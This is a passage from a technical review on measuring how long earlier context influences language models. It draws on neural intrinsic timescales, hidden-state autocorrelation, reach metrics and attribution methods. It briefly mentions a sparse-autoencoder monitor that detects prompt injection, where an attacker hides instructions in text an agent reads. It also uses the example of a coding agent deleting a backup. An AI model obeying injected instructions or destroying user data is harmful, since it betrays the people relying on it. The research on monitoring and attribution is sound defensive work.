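The difference at 400 tokens suggests that keeping the passage in the context prolongs its effect, and the 36 percent figure suggests that the effect can persist through the text written in response. But two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time, only because the model samples its words at random. Some of the runs that Kaplanski counted as moved would probably have ended in a different cluster without the insertion, so an experiment on free-running text needs pairs of runs under identical conditions as a baseline.

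## Reading timescales from activity without intervening

A swap experiment needs at least two runs of the system for every change, and with a living brain it also needs control over what the subject sees or hears. Measuring the intrinsic timescale, the time over which activity stays correlated with itself, requires neither. Many neuroscientists use this timescale to estimate how long past input matters. There is some support for doing this in brains, but in language models the estimate can be too long or too short.

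### From spikes to a timescale

The standard procedure comes from John Murray and colleagues, who in 2014 pooled recordings that six research groups had made from single neurons in 26 monkeys. They used only the start of each trial, when the monkey was waiting for a task to begin and had little to respond to. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the waiting period into bins of length Δ, here 50 milliseconds, and count the neuron's spikes (its electrical pulses) in each bin.
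2. Take two bins that lie $k$ bins apart and correlate their counts across trials. The correlation coefficient subtracts each bin's own average, so a rise in activity that happens on every trial doesn't add to it.
3. Repeat for all pairs of bins and all neurons in the brain area.
4. Fit an exponential decay with an offset, and read off $\tau$:

$$R(k\Delta) = A\left[\exp\left(-\frac{k\Delta}{\tau}\right) + B\right]$$

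The curve falls toward a floor of $AB$, and $\tau$ is the lag at which the part above the floor has dropped to 37 percent of its starting height. If $A$ is 0.2, $B$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds, the correlation is 0.094 at a lag of 100 milliseconds and 0.047 at 200. Subtracting the floor of 0.02 leaves 0.074 and 0.027, and the second is 37 percent of the first. The floor includes the effect of any fluctuation much slower than the waiting period, which could be as short as half a second.

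| Brain area | $\tau$ in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Middle temporal area (visual motion) | 64–77 |
| Primary somatosensory cortex (touch) | 65 |
| Secondary somatosensory cortex | 149 |
| Lateral intraparietal area | 91–138 |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | 127–195 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 176–188 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 257–340 |

The ranges come from recordings by different groups. Timescales lengthen from sensory to prefrontal areas, in nearly the same order as the anatomical hierarchy defined by long-range connections.

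For three of these areas, the researchers also knew how long a reward kept affecting a neuron's firing. This duration put the areas in the same order as $\tau$ did, but it was about ten times as long, so $\tau$ greatly underestimated how long an event influences them.

### Many timescales in one area

Timescales vary widely among the neurons within an area, which a single value per area doesn't show. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* points out that even the anterior cingulate cortex, the slowest area in the table, contains many fast neurons.

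The largest survey so far is Shi, Zeraati and colleagues' *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* (2025). They analysed ten minutes of spontaneous activity from 27,960 neurons in 223 areas of the mouse brain. A single exponential often didn't fit a neuron's autocorrelation, so they tried mixtures of up to four. Even then, only 41 percent of the neurons gave a good fit. Noise or oscillations dominated the autocorrelations of the rest. Of the well-fitted neurons, half needed two timescales and about 13 percent three or more.

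To compare neurons, Shi and colleagues averaged each neuron's timescales, weighting each timescale by its share of the curve. The median of these averages was about five times longer in the midbrain and hindbrain than in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. Within the cortex, timescales rose with the anatomical hierarchy, but the correlation across 36 areas was only 0.41. They found no significant correlation in the thalamus. A slow timescale is therefore not a general sign of high-level processing.

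The slow timescales followed a power law across neurons, with an exponent near 2, though a log-normal distribution fitted about as well. This affects how to read an average curve. If timescales are distributed as $\tau^{-2}$ and each neuron's correlation decays exponentially, the average over neurons falls as one over the lag:

$$\int_0^\infty \tau^{-2}\, e^{-t/\tau}\, d\tau = \frac{1}{t}$$

The average over such a population has a power-law memory even though no single neuron does. A single $\tau$ fitted to that average would mostly reflect the range of lags the researcher chose to fit.

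### The same calculation on a language model

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, applied the method to hidden states. Each token takes the place of a time bin, and each text takes the place of a trial. For layer $\ell$, with $\phi_t$ as the hidden state at position $t$ and $T$ as the last position, the autocorrelation at a lag of $k$ tokens is

$$c_\ell(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-k} \cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\right]$$

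Before taking this product, they subtract the average hidden state at each position and rescale so that $c_\ell(0)$ is 1. The sum over lags, $\chi_\ell = \sum_k c_\ell(k)$, gives one number per layer without assuming a shape for the curve. For a pure exponential with a decay constant of 50 tokens, the sum is about 50. But if the curve levels off at a floor above zero, the floor adds to the sum in proportion to the length of the text, so a floor of 0.1 over 200 tokens adds 20.

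To find out what produces the correlation, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a subject or a grammatical role. A feature is active at a token if its weight there isn't zero, and its persistence is the number of consecutive tokens on which it stays active. A feature active on tokens 41 to 44 and again on token 60 has runs of 4 tokens and 1 token, so its average persistence is 2.5.

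If two hidden states contain the same feature, their dot product goes up. So the autocorrelation should be high at a given lag if many features present at one position are still present that many tokens later.

### A language whose structure is known

Nobody knows the true hidden variables of English, so Cagnetta and Acevedo first used an artificial language. Every sentence starts as one hidden symbol. Fixed rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. A hidden symbol one level above the tokens produces two of them, a symbol two levels above produces four, and so on. The rules are unambiguous, so anyone who knows them can recover every hidden symbol from the tokens.

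They trained a five-layer transformer on this language until its loss was almost the lowest possible. At position 31, the last token it reads, the network has to predict token 32. Three hidden symbols summarise the recent past for this purpose. One covers tokens 29 and 30, another covers tokens 25 to 28, and another covers tokens 17 to 24. The network can form each summary only once it has read the last token that the summary covers. This determines which earlier positions can share a summary with position 31:

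| Lag | Positions | Summaries shared with position 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Two-token, four-token and eight-token |
| 2–3 | 28–29 | Four-token and eight-token |
| 4–7 | 24–27 | Eight-token |
| 8 or more | 23 and earlier | None of the three |

If persistent summaries cause the autocorrelation, it should fall in steps after lags 1, 3 and 7. In layer 4 it fell sevenfold between lags 3 and 4 and thirteenfold between lags 7 and 8. Hidden symbols encoded at both positions accounted for 52 to 95 percent of the correlation at lags 1 to 7. During training, the steps appeared one at a time, short lags first, as the network learned larger units. These results come from one set of rules and one training run.

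Before training, the autocorrelation was the same at every lag, and higher in deeper layers. This is because attention is nearly uniform, so every position averages much the same text. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found equally flat integration windows in an untrained GPT-2, so the passive and causal measurements agree for untrained models.

### Five language models

Cagnetta and Acevedo tested Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on real text from Wikipedia and The Pile, a large mixed collection. In all five models, both the summed autocorrelation and the median persistence rose with depth, though persistence levelled off or dipped in the last quarter of the layers. The correlation between the two across layers ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the text. These correlations alone are weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate.

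Persistence is short. In Gemma 2 2B, the average over the 1,000 most active features rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8. Some features last for tens of tokens, but fewer than 1 percent in any layer average more than 25. The rule for ending an episode also affects the measurement. Some features drop out for one token and then return, and ignoring these gaps raises a layer's average persistence by 10 to 44 percent.

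A feature that is often active will have long runs by chance. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the token positions within each text, which preserves how often each feature is active but destroys the order. In Gemma 2 2B, persistence after shuffling stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every depth, so most of the growth in persistence with depth depends on token order.

Shuffling instead turned the autocorrelation into a flat line, which was higher in deeper layers. The line comes from the part of the hidden state that all tokens of a text share, which could reflect the subject, language or format. It corresponds to the floor in the formula for neurons. When the researchers subtracted each text's average hidden state, the floor disappeared. The summed autocorrelation then rose through only the first half of the layers, rather than all of them, and stayed roughly level after that.

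The shared part isn't necessarily an artefact, as Cagnetta and Acevedo note, because a subject can matter throughout a text. But the method can't measure how long the shared part lasts. The samples for the persistence measurements were only 150 to 225 tokens long, too short to distinguish a topic that lasts 2,000 tokens from one that never ends. Short samples also bias a fitted $\tau$, for which there are separate corrections.

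As a last check, they took long episodes of persistent features in a deep layer, deleted one feature's direction from every hidden state in the episode except the last, and recomputed the correlation with that last state. The table shows the fall in autocorrelation on the two text collections.

| Model | One persistent feature removed | One active but non-persistent feature removed | All active features removed |
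|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2–3.9% | 0.0% | 59–68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0–3.2% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2–4.4% | 0.0–0.1% | 64–68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8–7.3% | 0.1–0.2% | 66–68% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2–13.3% | 0.7% | 44–60% |

Part of the contrast between the first two columns comes from the size of the features. In Gemma 2 9B, the persistent feature typically made up about four times as much of the hidden state's squared length as the non-persistent one. The researchers also edited recorded states without having the model recompute the later state from the edited ones, as it would in a swap. The result therefore shows which features make up the correlation, but not whether the earlier state influenced the later one.

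### Does a long timescale mean a long window?

*Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* states the usual view in neuroscience, that intrinsic timescales define the window in which earlier activity can influence present dynamics. The most direct evidence comes from *Slow cortical dynamics and the accumulation of information over long timescales* (2012). Researchers recorded from electrodes on the brains of people watching intact and scrambled films. Regions with long receptive windows, identified by their more reliable responses to the intact films than to the scrambled ones, also had relatively larger slow fluctuations.

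Two other studies connect a neuron's or region's timescale at rest to what it does during a task. In *Intrinsic neural timescales in the temporal lobe support an auditory processing hierarchy*, Cusinato, Alnes and colleagues (2023) found that, in 11 patients, electrodes that showed longer timescales before a tone recorded later responses to it. In *Intrinsic neuronal dynamics predict distinct functional roles during working memory*, Wasmuht, Spaak and colleagues (2018) found that neurons with longer timescales in monkeys' prefrontal areas carried more information about remembered items during the delay before a response. These results make a link between timescale and window more plausible, but neither a late response nor a stable memory measures the window.

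The slow fluctuations followed the film, so they may reflect slow changes in the film itself, such as a scene that lasts a minute. A region with no memory that responds only to the present scene would also fluctuate slowly. Rudelt, González Marx and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system*, tested this kind of explanation by comparing mice that watched a film with mice that saw a blank grey screen. The median timescale in visual cortex differed by only 0.3 percent, and higher areas were slower in both conditions, so these timescales come mostly from the brain.

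Timescales may not be fixed, however. *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* reports that timescales lengthened along the visual hierarchy in anaesthetised rats and in running mice. The trend was weaker in mice that stayed still and absent in awake rats whose bodies were restrained.

A language model has no equivalent of the grey screen. Another way to isolate a brain's own fluctuations is to show the same film many times, subtract the average response and correlate what is left. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* calls the results temporal noise correlations. This method wouldn't work on a language model, because the same text produces the same hidden states every time and subtracting the average would leave nothing. All of a model's autocorrelation comes from the text and from what the model does with it,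 and a recording alone can't separate the two.

A simple example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a unit keeps half of its previous value at each token and adds the current input, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + u_t$, so the effect of changing one past input halves with every further token. We can compare inputs that are unrelated to one another with inputs that follow a slowly changing topic, whose correlation shrinks by only 1 percent per token of separation.

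| Lag in tokens | Effect of changing one input | Autocorrelation, unrelated inputs | Autocorrelation, slow topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.37 |

The unit is the same in both cases and retains almost nothing after ten tokens. With the slow topic, its measured timescale is about 100 tokens, entirely because of the input.

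Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly a hidden state still points along a feature's direction some tokens after the feature was active. They compared ordinary documents with texts assembled from sentences of different documents. The alignment faded faster in the assembled texts, in both models they tried, so part of the persistence depends on the text staying on one subject. The experiment doesn't show what accounts for the rest. A change of subject could also make the model drop information it would otherwise have kept, as Chien and Honey suggest for the brain.

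The opposite failure, a short timescale with a long window, can occur because a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, can leave information at an early position and use attention to retrieve it when needed. In the artificial language, for example, a network that treated the two halves of a sentence as independent could not get its loss on the last token below 0.201, but the trained network reached 0.156. Its prediction therefore depends on the first 16 tokens, which are all at least 15 positions behind the last token it reads. Yet the autocorrelation in layer 4 has almost collapsed by lag 8, and Cagnetta and Acevedo could not detect the summary of the first half in that layer's state at position 31. Presumably the final layer retrieves the summary from an earlier position.

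The dot product also misses a variable that the model encodes in one direction at one position and in another direction later. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest comparing their measure with the matrix of correlations between all pairs of numbers in the two states, which would capture such a variable.

Finally, a model's timescale depends on where in the text one measures it. *Priors in Time* (2025) found noticeably different autocorrelations at different positions. Fitting $\tau$ to a brain area's activity assumes that the statistics stay the same throughout the recording, which is not true for a language model.

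### Predicting the response to a push

For a physical system in thermal equilibrium, fluctuation–dissipation relations predict the response to a small push from how the system fluctuates when undisturbed, so no intervention is needed. A weight on a spring in thick oil jitters slightly because molecules hit it. If a chance displacement takes a second to die out, the weight will also take about a second to settle after a gentle tap. In the example above, the unit with unrelated inputs behaves like this, and its first two columns are identical.

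Cagnetta and Acevedo ask whether a similar relation holds for transformers, so that layers with longer autocorrelations also pass on the effect of a changed token over longer distances. They have not tested this, and they don't expect it to hold automatically, because a transformer is not a system in equilibrium.

Existing measurements agree with it loosely. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found longer integration windows in later layers, and autocorrelations also grow with depth. Pythia-160M has been measured both ways. Xiang found that a prompt's influence fades fastest in the first layer and much more slowly, at roughly similar rates, in the middle and last layers. The autocorrelation after subtracting each text's average has a similar profile, rising in the early layers and then levelling off. But the studies used different texts and distances, and agreement on how a few layers rank doesn't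 show that one curve predicts the other.

A proper test would compute the autocorrelation and the word-swap curve for the same layers on the same texts, then repeat both on texts assembled from unrelated sentences. If the autocorrelation shrinks but the swap curve does not change, the original autocorrelation mostly reflected the structure of the input.

### What it would take to measure an agent

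Cagnetta and Acevedo analysed written text, not the actions of an agent. Luo and colleagues come closer. They built a sparse autoencoder that learns a separate timescale for each feature, by giving feature $j$ a running state

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

where $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activation at the current token. A coefficient $\lambda_j$ of 0.5 keeps information for a token or two, and one of 0.99 for about 100 tokens. Most features turned out fast, with a small number of slow ones. The researchers then used these features to monitor for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and intervening on them affected the monitor's judgement. This shows that persistent features can influence an output, but the timescales are those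 of hidden states and not of behaviour.

To compute a timescale for behaviour, researchers would first have to turn actions into numbers. For a coding agent, they could record 1 for every step at which it runs the tests and 0 for every other step, or use a vector that describes each command. They would then run the same task many times and subtract the average at each step, because in most runs the agent will read files early and edit them later, whatever it remembers. An agent is easier to study this way than a fixed text because its words are sampled at random, so repeated runs differ, and researchers can correlate the deviations from the average at steps $t$ and $t+k$ across runs.

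The runs would have to be much longer than the timescale being measured. If the timescale is 20 steps, a 30-step run ends before the curve levels off, and several hundred steps would be safer. Runs that finish early also skew the data, because the later steps then come only from runs in which the agent was slow or stuck.

The procedure would measure how long a chance deviation lasts. If an agent happens to skip the tests at step 10 and keeps skipping them until step 50, the correlation will extend over 40 steps. That would be useful to know because persistent errors are worse than brief ones, but it wouldn't measure how long the agent's instructions govern its behaviour. An instruction that is the same in every run affects the average, which the procedure subtracts, so its influence becomes visible only when some runs have a different instruction.

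## Turning a decay curve into a number

An influence curve gives an effect for every distance, but people comparing models usually want one number for how far back a model's behaviour depends on its context, such as about 500 tokens. This number, the reach, depends on the rule used to calculate it from the curve, and two reasonable rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Four rules, two curves

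Suppose one model's influence falls exponentially with distance, as $e^{-d/100}$, and another's falls as $1/d$. Four rules are common:

- The threshold distance is where the effect drops below a chosen level.
- The half-life is the number of further tokens over which the effect halves.
- The 90 percent distance is the distance within which 90 percent of the total influence lies.
- The decay exponent is the steepness of the curve on log-log axes.

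| Rule | $e^{-d/100}$ | $1/d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.01 | 461 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Threshold of 0.001 | 691 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Half-life | 69 tokens | 1 token at distance 1; 1,000 tokens at distance 1,000 |
| 90 percent distance, 1,000-token test | 230 tokens | about 500 tokens |
| 90 percent distance, 100,000-token test | 230 tokens | about 32,000 tokens |
| Decay exponent | No fixed value: 0.1 at 10 tokens, 10 at 1,000 | 1 |

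With a threshold of 0.01, the model with the exponential curve has the longer reach, but with 0.001 the model with the $1/d$ curve does, because the curves cross at about 650 tokens. The half-life describes the exponential completely but means little for $1/d$, which halves whenever the distance doubles.

The two 90 percent rows differ because of how the totals grow. For the exponential, the share of influence within $d$ tokens is $1 - e^{-d/100}$, which reaches 0.9 at $d = 100 \ln 10 \approx 230$. Making the test longer adds almost nothing to the total. For $1/d$, the share is roughly $\ln d / \ln N$, where $N$ is the length of the test, so the 90 percent distance is about $N^{0.9}$. A $1/d$ curve therefore has no 90 percent distance independent of the test length, and neither does a power law with a smaller exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, the distance is always about 81 percent of the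 test length.

If the exponent $\alpha$ is above 1, the total influence is finite, and 90 percent of it comes from within about $10^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ tokens on an unlimited text. This distance is extremely sensitive to $\alpha$. Two versions of Barenholtz's measurement gave exponents of 1.18 and about 1.3, which would make the distance roughly 360,000 tokens in the first case and 2,200 in the second. Both figures extrapolate beyond the distances he tested.

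The choice of output measure can matter even more. For small shifts, Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly proportional to the square of total variation, so a $1/d$ curve in total variation becomes a $1/d^2$ curve in divergence. The 90 percent distance then falls from 32,000 tokens to about 10 for the same model.

Another weakness of threshold distances is that they depend on the curve's height as well as its shape. Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues (2021) show in *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* that recording only a few of a network's neurons lowers its autocorrelation at every lag but leaves the decay constant unchanged. In their example, 5 percent of the events were enough to recover a timescale of 49.5 steps. If a weak measurement lowers the exponential in the table tenfold at every distance, its 0.01 threshold distance drops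 from 461 tokens to 230, while its half-life stays at 69.

Neuroscientists also use several rules to measure intrinsic timescales. *IntrinsicTimescales.jl* (Çatal and Northoff, 2025) describes a software package that offers six, including the time for the autocorrelation to fall to one half, to $1/e$ (37 percent) or to zero, the area under the curve, and the fitted decay constant. For a pure exponential, most of these differ only by a fixed factor. But for an equal mix of two exponentials with decay constants of 10 and 1,000 steps, the time to one half is 34 steps, the time to $1/e$ is 307 and the area is 505.

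### Why a curve might be exponential or a power law

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) explains how the two shapes arise in sequences of symbols. In a Markov process, each symbol depends only on the one before it. For example, in a string of 0s and 1s where each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each further step multiplies this by 0.8, so the correlation at distance $d$ is $0.8^d$. In general, the multiplier is $\lambda_2$, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. The mutual information between two symbols, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other, eventually falls as $\lambda_2^{2d}$.

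If the visible symbols depend on the hidden states of a Markov process, their mutual information still falls at least exponentially. Letting each symbol depend on the last 1,000 symbols would allow slower decay, but even with only four possible symbols, the table would need about $10^{602}$ entries. In two exceptions, the mutual information can level off at a constant instead of falling to zero. One is a process that can never leave the group of states it started in. For example, if each document is entirely in French or entirely in English, any word reveals the language of every other word, at any distance. The other is a process that cycles through groups of states in a fixed order. If vowels and consonants strictly alternate, any letter reveals whether the letter 1,000 places later is a vowel.

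A hierarchical process grows a sequence differently. Start with one symbol, replace it with two, replace each of those with two, and so on, with each new symbol copying its parent with probability 0.9. Two symbols 1,024 places apart typically have a common ancestor about 10 generations up, so the path between them through the tree has only about 20 steps. The correlation still shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, but the number of steps grows as $2\log_2 d$. Squaring the correlation, which for weakly related binary symbols is proportional to the mutual information, gives

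$$0.8^{\,4\log_2 d} = d^{-1.29}$$

| Distance | Squared correlation, Markov chain | Squared correlation, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.005 |
| 1,024 | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 0.0001 |

Lin and Tegmark simulated this tree and obtained the predicted power law. They proved that some context-free grammars, the family of rule systems that build sentences in this nested way, behave the same way. They also found that mutual information between characters in English and French text fell roughly as a power law. But real text has sources of long-range structure other than sentence grammar. Much of the distant information in their Wikipedia sample seemed to come from HTML-like markup, and much of that in the French sample from poems.

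This argument is about text, but a model's influence curve can have a similar shape for other reasons. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a transformer's loss falls roughly as a power law with position in the context, and leaves open whether the cause is language or the model's architecture and training. For hidden states, language cannot be the only cause, because Xiang found approximate power laws in untrained networks too, and their exponents changed by at most 0.01 when the sentences after the prompt were shuffled.

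### Telling the shapes apart

Over a short range, a few exponentials added together can pass for a power law. This sum stays within 13 percent of $1/d$ everywhere from 10 to 1,000 tokens:

$$0.23\,e^{-d/10} + 0.023\,e^{-d/100} + 0.0027\,e^{-d/1000}$$

At 3,000 tokens the sum is 40 percent of $1/d$, and at 10,000 it is about 800 times smaller than $1/d$. If we count only influence from more than 10 tokens back, 90 percent of the sum's total comes from within about 1,600 tokens. For $1/d$ on a 100,000-token text, 90 percent comes from within about 40,000 tokens.

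*VORT* (2026), a memory design for transformers, approximates a power law with a sum of exponentials. At lags above 2,000, it retrieved the right item 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for a single exponential. Lin and Tegmark use a similar approximation to explain the LSTM's success with language. Each layer forgets exponentially, but if the timescales grow by a constant factor from layer to layer, the whole network approximates a power law. In text they generated with a trained LSTM, mutual information fell roughly as a power law, though at long distances it was lower than in the training text.

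A useful check is the local exponent, the steepness between two neighbouring measurements:

$$\alpha_{\text{loc}} = -\,\frac{\ln I(d_2) - \ln I(d_1)}{\ln d_2 - \ln d_1}$$

| Curve | 50–100 tokens | 100–200 | 200–400 | 400–800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-d/100}$ | 0.72 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 5.77 |
| $1/d$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum of three exponentials | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| $1/d$ plus a floor of 0.002 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

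A single exponential is easy to recognise because its local exponent doubles with every doubling of distance. The local exponent of the sum of three exponentials fluctuates around 1, so with modest noise nobody could distinguish the sum from a power law.

The local exponent can also show that a single fitted exponent is misleading. Xiang's fit for layer 11 of an untrained Pythia-160m gave 0.40, but the local exponent rose from 0.21 to 0.53 within the measured range. Extrapolating with 0.40 would therefore overestimate the influence beyond that range.

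A close fit is weak evidence for a formula. Xiang fitted two formulas to the local exponents of an untrained Pythia-1b, and from layer 3 onward both explained more than 98 percent of the variation. Comparing errors on held-out data, as Skrill and Norman-Haignere did with seven formulas, prevents a formula from being chosen just because it has more parameters, but it doesn't show which formula holds beyond the range of the data. The most informative additional measurement is at a distance where the formulas' predictions differ. For the sum of exponentials and $1/d$, that distance is several thousand tokens.

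### Short recordings shorten the timescale

Timescales fitted to an autocorrelation tend to be too short when the recording is short. *A flexible Bayesian framework for unbiased estimation of timescales* (Zeraati, Engel and Levina, 2022) shows this with simulated signals whose timescales were known. It happens mainly because researchers don't know the signal's true average, so they subtract the average of the recording instead. That average shifts with any slow fluctuation, so subtracting it removes part of the fluctuation.

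If the decay constant is 100 tokens and each text is 1,000 tokens long, subtracting each text's average lowers the whole curve by about 0.18. After rescaling to start at 1, the curve falls to $1/e$ at about 73 tokens instead of 100. It also crosses zero at about 170 tokens, which the true curve never does, so a rule based on the zero crossing partly measures the length of the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo likewise subtracted each text's average hidden state in their calculation on language models. This removed the floor that came from shared topics, but it must also have shortened the remaining correlation.

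Using one average for all the recordings reduces the bias if they share the same underlying average. If they don't, the differences between them look like an extra, very slow timescale. Because the bias depends on a recording's length, timescales from recordings of different lengths are not comparable. An agent with 50-step runs could appear to have a shorter timescale than one with 500-step runs even if the two behave identically.

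Zeraati and colleagues correct the bias by simulation:

1. Choose a model of the signal with known timescales, such as a sum of random processes that each have an exponential autocorrelation.
2. Draw candidate timescales from a wide range, and simulate data with the same duration, number of trials, mean and variance as the real data.
3. Compute the autocorrelation of the simulated data exactly as for the real data, and keep the candidates whose curve is close to the real one.
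4. Draw new candidates near the ones kept, require a closer match, and repeat until few candidates pass.

This works because the simulated curves contain the same bias as the real one. The spread of the surviving candidates also shows how uncertain the estimate is. On simulated data with timescales of 5 and 80 milliseconds, the best estimates were 4.7 and 80 milliseconds. On recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, the best estimates were 8 and 70 milliseconds, while an ordinary fit gave 5 and 57.

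The same simulations can help a researcher decide how many timescales to include. Zeraati and colleagues compare how often each model's simulated curves come within a given distance of the real curve. An unnecessary second timescale lowers this rate, because the surviving candidates are spread over more combinations and many of them match less well. In their tests, the method identified the correct model even when two timescales, 20 and 80 milliseconds, produced a curve that looked like a single exponential. But it can compare only the models the researcher supplies, and it takes much more computing than an ordinary fit.

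When one simple process describes the signal well, fitting it directly to the signal takes less computation. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2026) simulated signals like those from brain scans, with a true timescale of 10 seconds. Fitting the autocorrelation gave 9.16 seconds on average, and fitting the signal itself by maximum likelihood gave 10.04. Individual maximum-likelihood estimates were still off by 1.7 seconds on average, so a single short recording gives an imprecise estimate even when the method has little bias.

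A better fit also can't correct a badly estimated curve. *iSTTC* (Pochinok, Hanganu-Opatz and Chini, 2026) points out that the autocorrelation itself depends on choices such as the width of the time bins and whether the data are continuous or cut into trials.

### Noise that looks like lasting influence

Many influence measures are squares or absolute values, which random error can only push upward on average. Suppose a researcher estimates an effect $m$ by averaging over $n$ texts, and the effect varies between texts with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected square of that average is

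$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar m^2\big] = m^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 8 texts and $\sigma = 0.4$, the added term is 0.02. This hardly matters if the true effect is 1 at 16 tokens. But if the true effect has fallen to 0.05 at 1,024 tokens, its square is 0.0025 and the expected measurement is 0.0225, which is nine times too large. The fitted exponent is then 0.46 instead of 0.72, so the influence seems to last much longer than it does.

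Xiang's remedy of multiplying estimates from different texts works because their errors are independent and cancel on average:

$$\widehat{m^2} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} m_a\, m_b$$

Lin and Tegmark avoid the same problem by estimating the correlation rather than its square. They also correct their mutual information estimates, because the usual formula underestimates entropy for small samples.

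Sampled behaviour has a similar floor. Suppose an agent runs the tests at a given step half the time, whatever its instructions. With 50 runs under each of two instructions, the two observed rates will differ by 0.08 on average, by chance alone. Comparing two sets of runs with identical instructions measures this floor.

Labelling Xiang's 16-token windows by their last tokens raised the exponents because it understates the ratios between the windows' distances. The first two windows are labelled 16 and 32, a doubling, but their centres are at 8.5 and 24.5, nearly a tripling. The same drop in influence then appears to happen over a smaller ratio of distances, so the curve looks too steep. For curves like Xiang's, this can raise the local exponent by up to 0.19, while labelling by the centre keeps the error below 0.03.

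### What to report

A statement such as "the model's reach is 500 tokens" can't be checked or compared without six further facts:

- What the researcher changed: a word, a sentence or a whole prompt, and what replaced it.
- Which output they measured, and with which distance. A change of one hidden state, a total variation and a divergence give different curves.
- The rule for reading off the reach, including any threshold, which they should fix before seeing the curve.
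- The range tested. If the curve is still falling slowly at the longest distance, the reach is only a lower bound, or a share of the influence within that range.
- The baseline: what the same procedure gives for identical contexts, scrambled text or an untrained model.
- An interval, with its level and what was resampled. Xiang resampled pairs of prompts and reported 95 percent intervals, while Spitzner and colleagues' software gives 75 percent intervals by default. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so resampling single tokens would make the interval too narrow.

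An invented example that meets these requirements might read: "We replaced one sentence in each of 400 encyclopedia articles with an unrelated sentence of equal length. We tested distances up to 8,000 tokens. The total variation between next-token distributions fell below 0.01 at a distance of 620 tokens (95 percent interval 540 to 730, resampling articles). Replacing the sentence with a paraphrase gave 0.002 at the same distance."

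## Tracing one output or action to earlier passages

An influence curve averages over many texts, so it can't show which earlier passage a particular decision depended on. If a coding agent deletes a backup at step 38, its developers want to know whether the cause was the user's instructions, a file it read at step 5 or its own note from step 30. Researchers call this problem attribution. The usual methods divide the context into passages, hold the output fixed and give each passage a score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) states that a passage should score highly if removing it makes the model much less likely to produce that output.

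### Deleting one passage at a time

The most direct method applies this standard to each passage in turn. For an output $y$ and a context $x$, the score of passage $i$ is

$$\mathrm{drop}_i = \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x \text{ without passage } i)$$

A drop of 0.69 in the output's natural-log probability means that removing the passage halves the probability of the output. The model scores the recorded output instead of writing a new one, so testing $n$ passages takes $n+1$ model calls.

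Liaw, Mehta and colleagues prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) that fewer calls can be enough. Their method weakens the attention to many tokens at once, by random amounts, and uses derivatives to estimate the effect of deleting each token alone. If the joint effects of weakening several tokens shrink quickly as more tokens are involved, as the method assumes, the number of calls does not grow with the length of the text. It does grow with the accuracy required, as $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many calls.

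Even exact single deletions, like single-word swaps, miss information that the context repeats. If two emails both give a deadline as Friday and a user asks for the deadline, deleting either email alone can leave the model's answer unchanged.

| Emails kept | Probability of "Friday" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only the first | 0.95 |
| Only the second | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either email alone changes nothing, so both scores are zero, although the answer depends entirely on the two emails. Other procedures divide the credit differently:

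| Procedure | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one, keep the other | 0 | 0 |
| Add one to a context with neither | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Add them in their original order | 0.90 | 0 |
| Average over both orders (the Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the first email is 20,000 tokens back and the second is 500 tokens back, adding them in order traces the answer to a distance of 20,000 tokens, while deleting each one on its own traces it to neither.

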